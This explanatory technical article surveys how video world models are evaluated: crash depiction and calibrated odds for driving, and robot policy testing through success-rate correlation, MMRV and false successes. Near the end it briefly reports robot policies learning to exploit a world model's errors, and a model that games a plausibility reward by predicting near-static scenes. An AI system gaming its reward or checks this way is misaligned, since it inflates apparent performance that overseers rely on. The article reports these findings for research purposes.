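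Chen and colleagues tested several newer general-purpose models, including Veo 3.1, Cosmos-Predict2 and Wan 2.2, on crash scenes. Each scene came with a text describing the collision, so the test measured whether a model could depict a crash on request rather than predict one. Software checked whether the vehicles' momentum and energy changed plausibly on impact. In one Veo 3.1 video, two vehicles nearly stopped when they hit each other and then sped up again.

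The researchers don't report how often the requested crash was missing, but their energy scores give an upper limit. The score runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and a video without a detected collision automatically gets 1. Cosmos-Predict2-14B averaged 0.60 and Veo 3.1 averaged 0.75, so at most 60% and 75% of their videos, respectively, lacked a detected collision. The true shares could be much lower, because videos with implausible crashes also raise the average.

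Further training on crash footage also improved the energy score of the smaller Cosmos-Predict2 model, from 0.86 to 0.55. Reference footage of crashes scored 0.25. But every test scene contained a crash, so the improvement doesn't show whether the retrained model also started to invent crashes on ordinary roads.

Yang and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't need real accidents. They added 88,000 clips from a driving simulator to their training data, some of them from a car that steered and changed speed at random. On real recordings from Waymo, this reduced the gap between the commanded and predicted paths from 1.18 to 0.86, compared with 1.89 for Vista. Vista and GEM most often avoided a crash by leaving the commanded path, so better path-following should help with missed collisions. Confirming that would require running the model on real crash scenes and near misses, and counting the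 collisions it missed and invented.

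## Whether predicted futures occur as often as real ones

Collision recall treats each prediction as right or wrong, but a planner must often act when several futures are possible. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car in 2 of 16 rollouts, the obvious estimate of the risk is 12.5%. That estimate is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that each outcome appears among its rollouts as often as it follows the same situation in reality.

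If hitting a pedestrian would be 50 times as bad as braking needlessly, a planner should brake whenever the probability of a collision exceeds about 2%. If the real probability is 10% but only 1% of the model's predicted futures end in a collision, the planner will drive on, no matter how plausible each future looks.

Estimates of how often driving software crashes depend on frequencies too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write the crash rate as an average over driving situations:

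$$P(A) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[P(A \mid x)\right]$$

Here $A$ is a crash, $x$ is a situation, including what the other road users do, and $P(x)$ is how often that situation arises in natural traffic. If cars in a world model brake hard half as often as real cars do, the estimated rate of crashes from hard braking will be about half the true rate. Hand-picked test scenarios have a similar problem, as *TeraSim* (2025) points out, because their mix doesn't match real traffic.

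Engineers can test dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and correct for the difference if they know how large it is. In importance sampling, they multiply each result by $P(x)/Q(x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often situation $x$ arises in reality and $Q(x)$ is how often it arises in the test. A text prompt that asks for a crash doesn't provide this ratio. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a prompted collision can serve as a training case, but a decision under uncertainty needs a calibrated collision risk.

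### Testing the odds when each scene happened once

A recording shows only one of the futures that could have followed. If it shows the car ahead braking, the chance of that might have been 5% or 95%. Weather forecasters have the same problem, because each day happens only once. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) explain in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that a single outcome can't reveal the distribution it came from, so forecasters have to judge many forecasts together. In *DriveOddsBench*, published in November 2026, Liu and colleagues adapted one of the forecasters' standard methods, the rank test, to driving video.

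The test starts with a single number from each video, such as the gap to the car ahead after four seconds. Let $Y$ be the real gap and $X_1, \dots, X_K$ the gaps in $K$ rollouts. If the model has the right distribution, $Y$ is just one more draw from it. The $K+1$ numbers are then exchangeable, which means that shuffling them doesn't change how likely any combination is. Each number is therefore equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on. If $R$ counts the rollouts with a smaller gap than the real one,

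$$P(R = r) = \frac{1}{K+1}, \qquad r = 0, 1, \dots, K$$

This holds whatever the distribution looks like, so an auditor can pool results from a quiet junction and a busy motorway without knowing the true odds in either. The real outcome falls outside the range of the rollouts when $R$ is 0 or $K$, which should happen with probability $2/(K+1)$. With 16 rollouts, that is 2 in 17, or 11.8%.

Values can tie when the measuring software loses track of a car and repeats its last reading. Liu and colleagues break ties at random. In their simulations with many ties, a test that counted only strictly smaller values rejected a perfect model every time. Random tie-breaking lowered the rejection rate to about 5%, as intended.

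For example, suppose the real gap is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 30 metres, and three models each generate four rollouts. The first model has the right range. The second generates gaps only from 15 to 25 metres, and the third places the car five metres too far ahead, at 15 to 35 metres. The table shows how often each rank occurs, rounded to whole percentages.

| Range of predicted gaps | 0 rollouts below the real gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
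|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 m (correct) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 15 to 25 m (too narrow) | 35% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| 15 to 35 m (shifted) | 45% | 20% | 18% | 13% | 5% |

The real gap can fall below or above all the gaps the narrow model predicts, but when it falls outside the shifted model's range, it is mostly below. More rollouts make this difference clearer. With 16 rollouts, the real gap would be below all the narrow model's gaps in 28% of cases and above them all in another 28%. It would be below all the shifted model's gaps in 31% of cases and above them all in almost none.

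Weather forecasters plot these counts as a rank histogram. *GenCast* (2023), a weather model paper, describes the usual interpretation: a U shape suggests too little spread, a dome suggests too much, and a peak at one end suggests a bias. But opposite biases in different scenes can also produce a U, so the shape alone isn't enough to identify the fault.

### Measuring real and generated clips alike

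The rank test needs distances, and a video contains only pixels. Liu and colleagues follow each target vehicle with three tracking programs, take the middle result, and find where the vehicle meets the road. On a flat road, its distance is

$$d = \frac{f h}{y}$$

where $h$ is the height of the camera, $f$ is its focal length in pixels, and $y$ is how many pixels below the horizon the vehicle meets the road. For a camera 1.5 metres up with a focal length of 500 pixels, a car 30 metres away touches the road 25 pixels below the horizon. An error of one pixel would move it to 31.25 metres.

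Errors this small matter because generated clips are blurred in a particular way. Most video models generate compressed codes rather than pixels. An autoencoder compresses each frame into a smaller code, the model generates new codes, and the autoencoder's second half turns these back into pictures. If this process smears the bottom edge of every generated car by a pixel, all the predicted gaps will be slightly off, and a flaw in the model's pictures could look like an error in its odds. So before measuring the real clip, the team compresses and reconstructs it with the same autoencoder, which gives both kinds of clip the same flaw.

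On 60 development scenes, the software found the right vehicle in at least 95% of cases. Its median error was 1.3 metres for the gap to a moving car ahead and 0.3 metres for the distance the ego vehicle travelled in four seconds. One in ten gap estimates was wrong by 6 metres or more. Random errors of the same size in real and generated clips add the same spread to both sides of the comparison, so they would not make a calibrated model fail and would more likely hide a fault.

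### Fixing the analysis in advance

Eleven models and five main quantities give 55 possible comparisons, and testing each at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average. Researchers could also try different time points until a result looked striking. Pre-registration guards against this by fixing the questions and analysis before anyone sees the results.

Liu and colleagues fixed each model's settings before generating its test clips, and fixed the analysis before measuring any clips. They registered the hypotheses that the real outcome falls outside all 16 rollouts too often and that the predicted gap to a car ahead is biased in one direction.

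The test of the first hypothesis compared the observed rate with 100,000 random reshuffles. Each reshuffle picked one video at random from each scene, real or generated, and treated it as the real one. The same video was used for all of a scene's measurements, because a real driver who brakes early can affect several of them at once.

The five main quantities, measured across 200 scenes, are the gap to a moving car ahead, the gap to a braking or stopped car ahead, the sideways position of a car in the next lane, the position of an oncoming vehicle, and the distance the ego vehicle travels.

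### All eleven models were too sure

The real value fell outside the range of all 16 rollouts in 28% to 61% of cases, and the reshuffling test rejected all eleven models. In the table, a percentile of 50 means the real value lies in the middle of the rollouts on average. A percentile above 50 means the model's values tend to be too small, so it places the car ahead too close or moves the ego vehicle too little.

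| Model | Type | Outside all 16 | Spread ratio | Gap ahead, real percentile | Ego distance, real percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbis 2 | Driving | 28.0% | 0.76 | 56 | 46 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | General | 29.5% | 0.70 | 49 | 38 |
| ReWorld-Video | Driving | 30.2% | 0.79 | 55 | 57 |
| Wan2.1-VACE | General | 40.6% | 0.66 | 68 | 56 |
| DrivingWorld | Driving | 42.4% | 0.63 | 33 | – |
| Cosmos3-Edge | General | 43.8% | 0.67 | 43 | 91 |
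| Epona | Driving | 49.5% | 0.57 | 26 | 21 |
| LTX-2.5 | General | 50.2% | 0.50 | 46 | 17 |
| Vista | Driving | 51.2% | 0.49 | 62 | 90 |
| VaViM | Driving | 54.5% | 0.36 | 75 | – |
| DriveLaW-Video | Driving | 61.2% | 0.42 | 57 | 81 |

The share outside the range depends on the number of rollouts. With only two, reality fell outside them just 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as it should, so a small audit could have missed the problem. With 16, it did so 2.4 to 5.2 times as often. The spread ratio avoids this dependence:

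$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}|X - X'|}{\mathbb{E}|X - Y|}$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are values from two rollouts of the same scene, and $Y$ is the real value. If the rollouts have the right distribution, two of them are as far apart on average as a rollout is from reality, and $\rho$ is 1. The ratio is lower if the rollouts vary too little or are shifted away from the real values. In the earlier example, the narrow model would have a ratio of 0.62 and the shifted one 0.85. If Orbis 2's values followed bell curves centred in the right place, its ratio of 0.76 would mean they had about 64% of the real spread. The team added this measure after seeing the results, so it describes the models but isn't one of the registered tests.

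Five models had a significant bias in the gap to a moving car ahead. Epona and DrivingWorld placed the car too far away, and VaViM, Wan2.1-VACE and Vista placed it too close. Placing it too far away is more dangerous for a planner, because it shows room that doesn't exist. In one scene, which the researchers chose to show this failure, the car ahead slowed and was 10.2 metres away after four seconds. Epona's 16 futures placed it between 20.7 and 31.9 metres away.

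The largest biases were in the ego vehicle's motion. Cosmos3-Edge, Epona, LTX-2.5, Vista and DriveLaW-Video missed the real distance in 70% to 77% of scenes, and their bias reached full size within 0.8 seconds, so they seem to start at the wrong speed. Missing information can't fully explain this, because Cosmos3-Edge received the full two seconds of video and had much the same bias. Vista received only one frame, which doesn't show the speed, but a calibrated model would generate a wide range of speeds in that case.

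The remedy depends on the type of error. For Orbis 2, Cosmos3-Nano and ReWorld-Video, real values fell both above and below the predicted range, which suggests that these models need more varied futures. DriveLaW-Video's rank histogram is also U-shaped, but because its ego vehicle moves too little and its oncoming vehicles stay in view too long. Adding variety to its futures would bring more real values within the predicted range without correcting either bias. Dirkson and Buehner warn of this mistake in weather forecasting, where adjusting the spread can make the histogram look better even as the forecasts get worse.

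Neither size nor training on driving explains the ranking. Orbis 2, with about one billion parameters, did better than Cosmos3-Nano with 16 billion and LTX-2.5 with 22 billion. Driving models took first place and the last three. ReWorld-Video missed in 30% of cases and DriveLaW-Video in 61%, although both have two billion parameters and received the last second of video. The eleven models differ in too many ways to rule out an effect of size. Testing for one would require several sizes of the same model, trained on the same footage.

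Checking a single time point can also miss errors in how a scene develops, since two cars can reach the same gap by different routes. Forecasters rank whole trajectories by first reducing each to one number. The method in *Assessing the calibration of high-dimensional ensemble forecasts using rank histograms* (2013), for instance, averages a trajectory's ranks over time. Liu and colleagues measured how central each trajectory was. At each moment, they ranked the real trajectory and the 16 generated ones from 1 to 17 and gave a trajectory with rank $r$ a score of $r(18 - r)$, which is 81 in the middle and 17 at either end. They then added up each trajectory's scores over time. The real trajectory should have the lowest total, meaning it is the least central, in 1 of 17 cases (5.9%), but it had the lowest total in 17% to 52% of cases.

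### A forecast that ignores the scene

A model can pass the rank test without using the video it is given. For example, a program could predict the gap to the car ahead by picking 16 gaps at random from other recordings of similar traffic. The real gap is like any other gap in that collection, so every rank is equally likely. Weather forecasters call this kind of prediction a climatological forecast, such as giving a 30% chance of rain every day because it rains on 30% of days.

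Proper scoring rules can expose such a forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule as proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. Liu and colleagues use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

Lower scores are better. The first term raises the score as predictions get farther from the real outcome $y$. The second lowers it as predictions spread out, so a forecaster whose predictions reflect its uncertainty scores better than one that is confident and wrong.

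In a simple example, the gap will be 10 metres in half of all scenes and 30 metres in the other half, and the camera image shows which. A program that ignores the image and picks 10 or 30 at random passes the rank test. Its predictions are on average 10 metres from the outcome and 10 metres from each other. CRPS subtracts half the second distance from the first, so the program scores 10 − 5 = 5. A model that predicts the correct gap from the image scores 0. A model that always predicts 20 metres is always off by 10, and its predictions don't vary, so nothing is subtracted and it scores 10.

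An auditor can express a model's score as the share of the climatological forecast's error that it removes:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{model}}}{\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{clim}}} = \frac{I - D}{U + I}$$

Here $I$ measures how much the starting video reveals about the outcome, $U$ is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect forecaster, and $D$ measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Orbis 2 removed 56% of the error and Cosmos3-Nano removed 45%. Vista and VaViM scored −17% and −30%, which is worse than the climatological forecast, so a table of past gaps would have predicted these quantities better than their videos did.

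A perfect model would reach $I/(U+I)$, which is below 100% whenever the starting video leaves anything uncertain, so Orbis 2's 56% doesn't mean it is 56% of the way to perfect. Nobody knows the value of $I/(U+I)$ for these scenes.

### Scenes with known odds

Another approach avoids the problem of having only one real future by using scenes where the probabilities are known, such as the roll of a fair die. An auditor can then test a model on a single scene. Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *CaliBench*, gave six image-to-video models nine such scenes and generated 32 clips of each. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *PAWBench*, tested eleven models on 50 scenes with 50 clips each. They knew the odds for 25 of these scenes but could only list the possible outcomes for the other 25.

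Both groups used a vision-language judge to read the outcome of each clip, and measured the error by total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat{p}, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}|\hat{p}_i - q_i|$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is how often outcome $i$ occurred and $q_i$ is its true probability. The result is the share of probability in the wrong place. A coin that lands heads in 70% of clips scores 0.2. Even a fair die would average about 0.16 over 32 rolls through chance alone, so small values mean little.

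In *CaliBench*, 28 of the 44 testable combinations of model and scene showed significant miscalibration. The same face came up in all 32 of Veo 3.1's dice clips. In the scene closest to road traffic, a person walks down a corridor to a T-junction whose two sides look identical. The person turned the same way in every Veo 3.1 clip, while Runway Gen-4.5 and Cosmos3-Super produced nearly even splits. An even split in 32 clips is only moderate evidence of calibration, because the test reliably detects a bias only when the split is about 74% to 26% or worse.

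Models sometimes predict rare outcomes too often. A roulette ball should land on green in 2.7% of spins, but five of the six models showed green more often than that, three of them in 14% or 15% of readable clips. Those percentages represent only a few clips per model.

The average total variation distance in *PAWBench* was 0.31, and the best model, Cosmos 3 Super, scored 0.21. Random draws from the true odds would have averaged 0.08. The judge's mistakes can't fully explain the gap. It agreed with people on 81% of the clips with a clear outcome, so its errors could add at most about 0.19 to the average, even if they all shifted it in the same direction. The remaining 0.12 or so would still be more than random draws produced in 99% of simulations.

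On the scenes without known odds, 50 clips showed between 42% and 72% of the possible outcomes, depending on the model. Doubling the number of clips revealed more outcomes for three of the four models Pu and colleagues checked, but it hardly improved the frequencies on the scenes with known odds. An auditor who generates more clips may find more of the dangerous futures without getting a better estimate of how likely they are.

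Pu and colleagues leave unreadable clips out when they calculate the distance, whereas Sadeghi and colleagues count them as errors in their overall score. This difference probably helps explain why Cosmos 3 Super comes first of eleven models in one group's benchmark and fifth of six in the other's. The model had the most accurate dice in *CaliBench* but produced only one readable playing card in 32 attempts.

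### Why the odds are hard to correct

One possible cause of narrow predictions is guidance, a setting that makes a video follow its prompt more closely but reduces variety. Sadeghi and colleagues varied guidance in Cosmos3-Super's videos of dice rolls. At the two lowest settings, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a fair die, but the share of readable clips fell from 97% at the default to 66% and 78%. But guidance doesn't explain the driving results well. Orbis 2, Epona and LTX-2.5 all ran without it, and reality fell outside their rollouts in 28%, 50% and 50% of cases, respectively. Cosmos3-Nano ran with strong guidance and came second.

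Changing the training data to correct a model's odds in one scene can also shift them in scenes where they should stay the same. Pu and colleagues trained five versions of Wan2.2 on clips of a falling pencil, with different shares falling to the left. They tested each version on an upright pencil, which should fall left half the time, and on one already leaning left, which should always fall left. No version got both right. With 20% left-falling clips in training, the upright pencil fell left fairly close to half the time, but the leaning one fell left only half the time. With 80%, the leaning pencil always fell left, but the upright one also fell left in about 98% of clips.

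The same could happen if engineers add braking or crash footage to a driving model's training data. The model might predict more braking everywhere, including on clear roads, instead of learning which situations make braking likely. A single average over all scenes might not reveal this.

Writing the desired outcome into the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. When Pu and colleagues requested outcomes in the correct proportions, all four models tested came closer to those proportions, but they produced the requested outcome in only 38% to 58% of clips. In traffic, someone would also have to know the correct proportions beforehand, and the model is supposed to estimate those for the planner.

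### What passing would leave open

None of the eleven driving models passed the rank test, but passing wouldn't have proved that a model was calibrated. On simulated data with 64 observations, about the number for one type of scene, a version of the test detected a shift of half a standard deviation only 52% of the time. Errors can also cancel when an auditor pools scenes. Dirkson and Buehner cite a case in which two forecasts with opposite biases and a third with too much spread combine to produce a flat histogram.

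The results cover five main quantities, measured from one front camera in US cities, with at most two seconds of video before each prediction. Argoverse 2 may resemble some models' training data more than others'. A model could get all five quantities right and still show cars running red lights too often or too rarely. The method can miss a car that vanishes after the video starts, because the software keeps the last reading for that car. Treating those readings as missing didn't change the conclusions for these models, but a vanished car is a serious enough fault to need a separate check.

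None of the models received the ego vehicle's future actions, so they also had to predict its motion. The results therefore show how well the models forecast ordinary driving, including what the human driver would do. A planner needs the probabilities of different futures given a candidate action, which may be one that no human driver would choose in that scene. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* lists frequency tests for long futures that follow a given action as an open problem.

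Crashes are too rare for a study of this size to check how often a model predicts them. If one clip in 1,000 ended in a crash, a calibrated model would produce about three crashes in its 3,200 rollouts, and the 200 real recordings would probably contain none. An auditor could not distinguish that model from one that predicted crashes at a tenth of the real rate.

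## Testing robot policies inside a world model

Robots fail at everyday tasks far more often than cars crash, so researchers can run a policy both inside a world model and on a real robot and compare the success rates. The main aim of testing in a world model is to save robot time. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work. Trials in a world model could also include scenes that would be dangerous to stage.

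### From a photograph to a success rate

A test begins with a real image of a scene, such as a mug beside a box, and an instruction. The policy runs in a closed loop with the world model. In each cycle, it chooses a short sequence of actions based on the latest frames, and the world model predicts the frames that follow. When the rollout ends, a person or a vision-language model judges whether the robot completed the task. Researchers calculate a predicted success rate over many starting scenes and compare it with the policy's success rate in real trials from matching starts. The closed-loop planner test in *WorldLens* had no such baseline from real trials.

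Many policies take the measured positions of the robot's joints as input, as well as images. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a world model that predicts both. A simpler system could return the policy's last command as if the arm had carried it out, but the policy would then get no sign that the arm had lagged or met an obstacle. An early error can also spread over many cycles of the loop. Tasks on the group's own robot took about 25 cycles, and most tasks from RoboChallenge, a public real-robot benchmark, took more than 80.

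Some researchers instead test in open loop, by replaying a policy's recorded actions in the world model. A replay can't reveal mistakes that the policy would make in response to wrong frames.

### Two measures of agreement

Let $s_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $\hat{s}_i$ its predicted rate, with averages $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{\hat{s}}$ over all the policies. The Pearson correlation is

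$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(\hat{s}_i - \bar{\hat{s}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{s}_i - \bar{\hat{s}})^2}}$$

It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope and height, and about 0 if the two rates have no linear relationship.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) checks the order of the policies:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|s_i - s_j|\;\mathbb{1}\left[(\hat{s}_i < \hat{s}_j) \neq (s_i < s_j)\right]$$

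The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the world model puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy it is misordered with, then averages these gaps over all $n$ policies. A perfect ranking scores 0, and swapping two policies that perform almost equally well raises the score only slightly.

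Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 50% and 55% of real trials, and the world model predicts 10%, 30% and 25%. Only the second and third policies are ranked in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 5 points, so MMRV is $(0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3$, or about 0.03. The correlation between real and predicted rates is 0.93. Both numbers look good, although the predicted rates are 10 to 30 points too low.

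### Google DeepMind's Veo study

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's robotics team published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), a comparison based on more than 1,600 real trials. The team further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings. The resulting world model takes the current images and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates matching video for four cameras: one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist.

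The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. Five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, gave 80 combinations of starting scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors, and others were in a different language or more specific than usual. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people scored it as a success or a failure.

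In these ordinary scenes, the world model ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real rates but were lower. One likely reason is that the model handles contact with small objects poorly, which the team lists first among its weaknesses. In one rollout, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

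The researchers also tested scenes unlike those in the training data. They changed the overhead photograph with an image editor, and a second version of Veo 2 generated the other three camera views. Each edit added one of four things: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as possible with real objects and ran five of the policies in them.

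For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the world model predicted that soft toys would affect performance least, the background more and an unfamiliar object most. The real trials largely confirmed this order, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. The correlation appears to be calculated from four points, one for each type of change. A standard 95% interval would then run from about −0.6 to almost 1, so the match in order is encouraging but could be due in good part to chance.

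The team also compared the five policies with one another under each type of change. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly, especially for changes to backgrounds and distractions. The comparison was less informative for unfamiliar objects, because all five policies rarely succeeded with them. The videos helped to explain these failures. For example, when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best policy moved towards a banana, which was more familiar from its training.

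### Unsafe behaviour in edited scenes

Choromanski and colleagues used the same editing method to look for unsafe behaviour. A language model kept only the proposed scenes that had a hazard and an ambiguous request, where responding safely depended on both the image and the words. The team left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without generating any video.

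In one edited scene, a person's hand was near a red block. Given the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the policy moved the gripper towards the block and touched the hand. In another, scissors lay on an open laptop, and the policy closed the laptop without moving them, which could have broken the screen. Choromanski and colleagues set up both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved unsafely in the same way in both.

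These reproductions show that the world model can reveal real weaknesses before anyone stages a dangerous trial, but not how often it does so. The paper reports examples, not the share of predicted unsafe behaviours that also occurred in reality. It also reports no real tests of scenes in which the predicted behaviour was safe. Such tests would reveal dangers that the model missed.

### Later results

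In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the world model HF-WM with six general-purpose policies, using 90 sessions for each. HF-WM received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judged the predicted video. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 2.4 percentage points. MMRV was 0.002, entirely because two policies had equal predicted success rates although one had one more real success than the other.

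*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trained its world model on 30 hours of unsupervised recordings of a robot attempting tasks proposed by a vision-language model. It then built 18 policies of deliberately varied quality and ran each 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the world model. *ProWorld* ran three policies on four tasks, with 200 real trials in total.

| World model | Points compared | Use of the policy | Correlation | 95% interval |
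|---|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM | 6 policies | Replayed actions | 0.983 | 0.85 to 0.998 |
| ProWorld | 12 pairs of policy and task | Closed loop | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| PlayWorld | 18 policies | Closed loop | 0.877 | 0.69 to 0.95 |

The intervals come from a standard method, Fisher's transformation. It converts the correlation to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ independent points. For HF-WM, $z$ is 2.38 and the standard error is 0.58, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 1.25 to 3.51. Converting back gives 0.85 to 0.998. The 540 sessions make each success rate more precise, but there are still only six policies, and a seventh could fall well off the line.

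The intervals overlap, so the table doesn't establish that HF-WM is the best model for testing policies. The studies also differ in ways that affect the correlation. With only 20 real trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points. If the true rates of the 18 PlayWorld policies were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, random error in both sets of measured rates would limit even a perfect world model to a correlation of about 0.93, which isn't far above PlayWorld's 0.877.

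ProWorld's correlation pools results across policies and tasks. If some tasks are much harder than others, a world model that gave all three policies the same success rate on each task could still have a high correlation. An engineer who wants to know which policy folds cloth best would need a comparison of the policies on that task alone.

HF-WM had the advantage of replayed actions, which can reveal the outcome, much as a recorded path can reveal a crash. If a policy misses a mug on the real robot, it may try again, and the recorded actions will include the second attempt. In closed loop, the world model has to show the miss before the policy can react to it. The replayed actions seem likely to have come from the real sessions. If so, the test also saves no robot time, because someone has to run the robot first.

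Yin and colleagues also compared how the policies failed. People labelled the failures in real and predicted trials by type, such as missed grasps and slips, and the proportions of each type broadly matched for several representative policies. The type of failure matters for safety because two policies can have the same success rate even if one tends to miss a glass and the other tends to knock it over, which may leave broken glass on the floor.

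Ma and colleagues studied policy testing inside world models on a larger scale, chaining 324,000 generated segments into complete trials, most of them 20 to 30 segments long. People then compared each trial with a real one. The study concluded that following the robot's actions consistently over a long rollout matters more than short-term realism. Its scoring system gives a video with the right outcome 3 if it looks good and 2 if it doesn't, while one with the wrong outcome gets 1 or 0. An average of 2 could therefore mean that every outcome was right, or that only two-thirds were. The scores also don't distinguish a false success, in which the model shows a real failure as a success, from the opposite error, which is usually less harmful.

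### False successes

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, counted both kinds of error. They ran four policies on three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, the physics simulator, and treated its outcomes as the truth. They then replayed the actions from all 240 trials in two world models, their own DreamTrue and the earlier Ctrl-World. People judged the videos without knowing which model or policy had produced them.

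| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| 144 failed trials shown as successes | 26 | 12 |
| 96 successful trials shown as failures | 13 | 11 |
| Average error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Correlation | 0.860 | 0.964 |

The researchers compared success rates over 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. The best-fitting line for Ctrl-World was

$$y = 0.919x + 0.087$$

where $x$ is the success rate in the simulator and $y$ the predicted rate. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would therefore appear to succeed 18% of the time, and one that never succeeds would appear to succeed in almost 9% of trials. At 90% the error nearly disappears, because few failures are left to turn into successes. The inflation is therefore greatest for the worst policies, yet the correlation is still 0.86.

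A predicted average success rate can be close to the real one because false successes and false failures cancel out. DreamTrue's was only 0.4 percentage points too high, because its 11 false failures almost cancelled its 12 false successes. Yet about one in eight of its predicted successes was false, compared with about one in four for Ctrl-World. DreamTrue had also trained on recordings from RoboTwin, which may explain some of its lead.

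False successes probably come from survivorship bias in the training data, since robots succeed in nearly all the recordings. Yin and colleagues found that "hallucinated success" was the most common failure in their comparison models. Tu and colleagues report that existing world models followed actions less closely in failed trials than in successful ones. But the failed trials were real robot runs that the group recorded separately, while the successful ones came from the DROID dataset, so differences between the recordings could explain part of that gap.

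One remedy is to train the model on more failures. The ProWorld team created them by taking successful simulated trials and shifting the arm slightly before the gripper closed, so that the gripper missed. Without these examples, the fitted line was $y = 0.76x + 18.4$, where $x$ is the real success rate and $y$ the predicted rate, both in percent. With them, it was $y = 0.82x + 10.5$. At a real success rate of 10%, the predicted rate fell from 26% to about 19%. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so correlation alone would not show most of the improvement.

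Li and colleagues had no recordings of what would follow their altered actions, so they trained a second model to recognise visible errors, such as an object that rises after a missed grasp. They used its scores to train DreamTrue further. On 160 altered action sequences, the share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48% to 6%. A measure of how closely the gripper followed its commanded path barely changed, from 0.874 to 0.883. The gripper therefore already moved accurately before the further training, even though its effect on objects was wrong in nearly half of the videos.

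A model can also score well on such rewards by predicting very little motion. When Tu and colleagues rewarded HF-WM only for physical plausibility, some scenes became almost static and others contradicted the robot's actions, so they had to reward action-following as well.

Training a policy inside a world model, like planning with one, favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Yin and colleagues saw this with a world model trained on human demonstrations. The policy learned to exploit the model's errors, and its success rate on the real robot fell. Training inside PlayWorld instead raised real-world success by up to 65%.

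### Faster generation can spoil the comparison

Generating video is slow, so engineers may use fewer denoising steps to save time. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) measured the effect of using fewer steps with a test procedure called WorldGym. They compared five versions of a world model that differed in how they compressed and reconstructed images. Three robot policies acted in closed loop on 17 tasks, and a vision-language model judged their success.

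In three versions, the encoder had learned only to preserve the image. Their correlations with real success were 0.49 to 0.57 with ten denoising steps, but only 0.15 to 0.21 with two. The standard errors were between 0.07 and 0.10, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. In the other two versions, the encoder had also learned how frames change as the robot acts, and the correlations with two steps were still 0.51 and 0.67. Each version was trained only once for this test, so training them again could change which of these two scores higher.

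A rough calculation shows what the drop means for choosing a policy. If real and predicted success rates follow bell curves, the chance of putting two randomly chosen results in the right order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For the standard version, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.21, which lowers this chance from 67% to 57%. With two steps, the world model would therefore put the worse result first in about 43% of comparisons. The pictures deteriorated much less, with perceptual error rising by only about a fifth. Anyone who validates a world model at one setting and then uses a faster one needs to compare the faster one with real trials too.

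### Ranking, success rates and rare harm

A low MMRV is the most direct evidence that a world model can be used to choose between policies, and a high correlation supports the same use. The evidence applies best to policies, tasks and scenes like those in the comparison. Ranking 18 policies of deliberately varied quality is also easier than ranking two successive versions of one policy. If the versions differ by 3 percentage points, putting them in the wrong order adds at most 0.03 to each version's term in MMRV, so a low score doesn't show that the model can be used to rank them correctly. An engineer who needs to compare such similar versions should validate the model on pairs of policies that are about as close.

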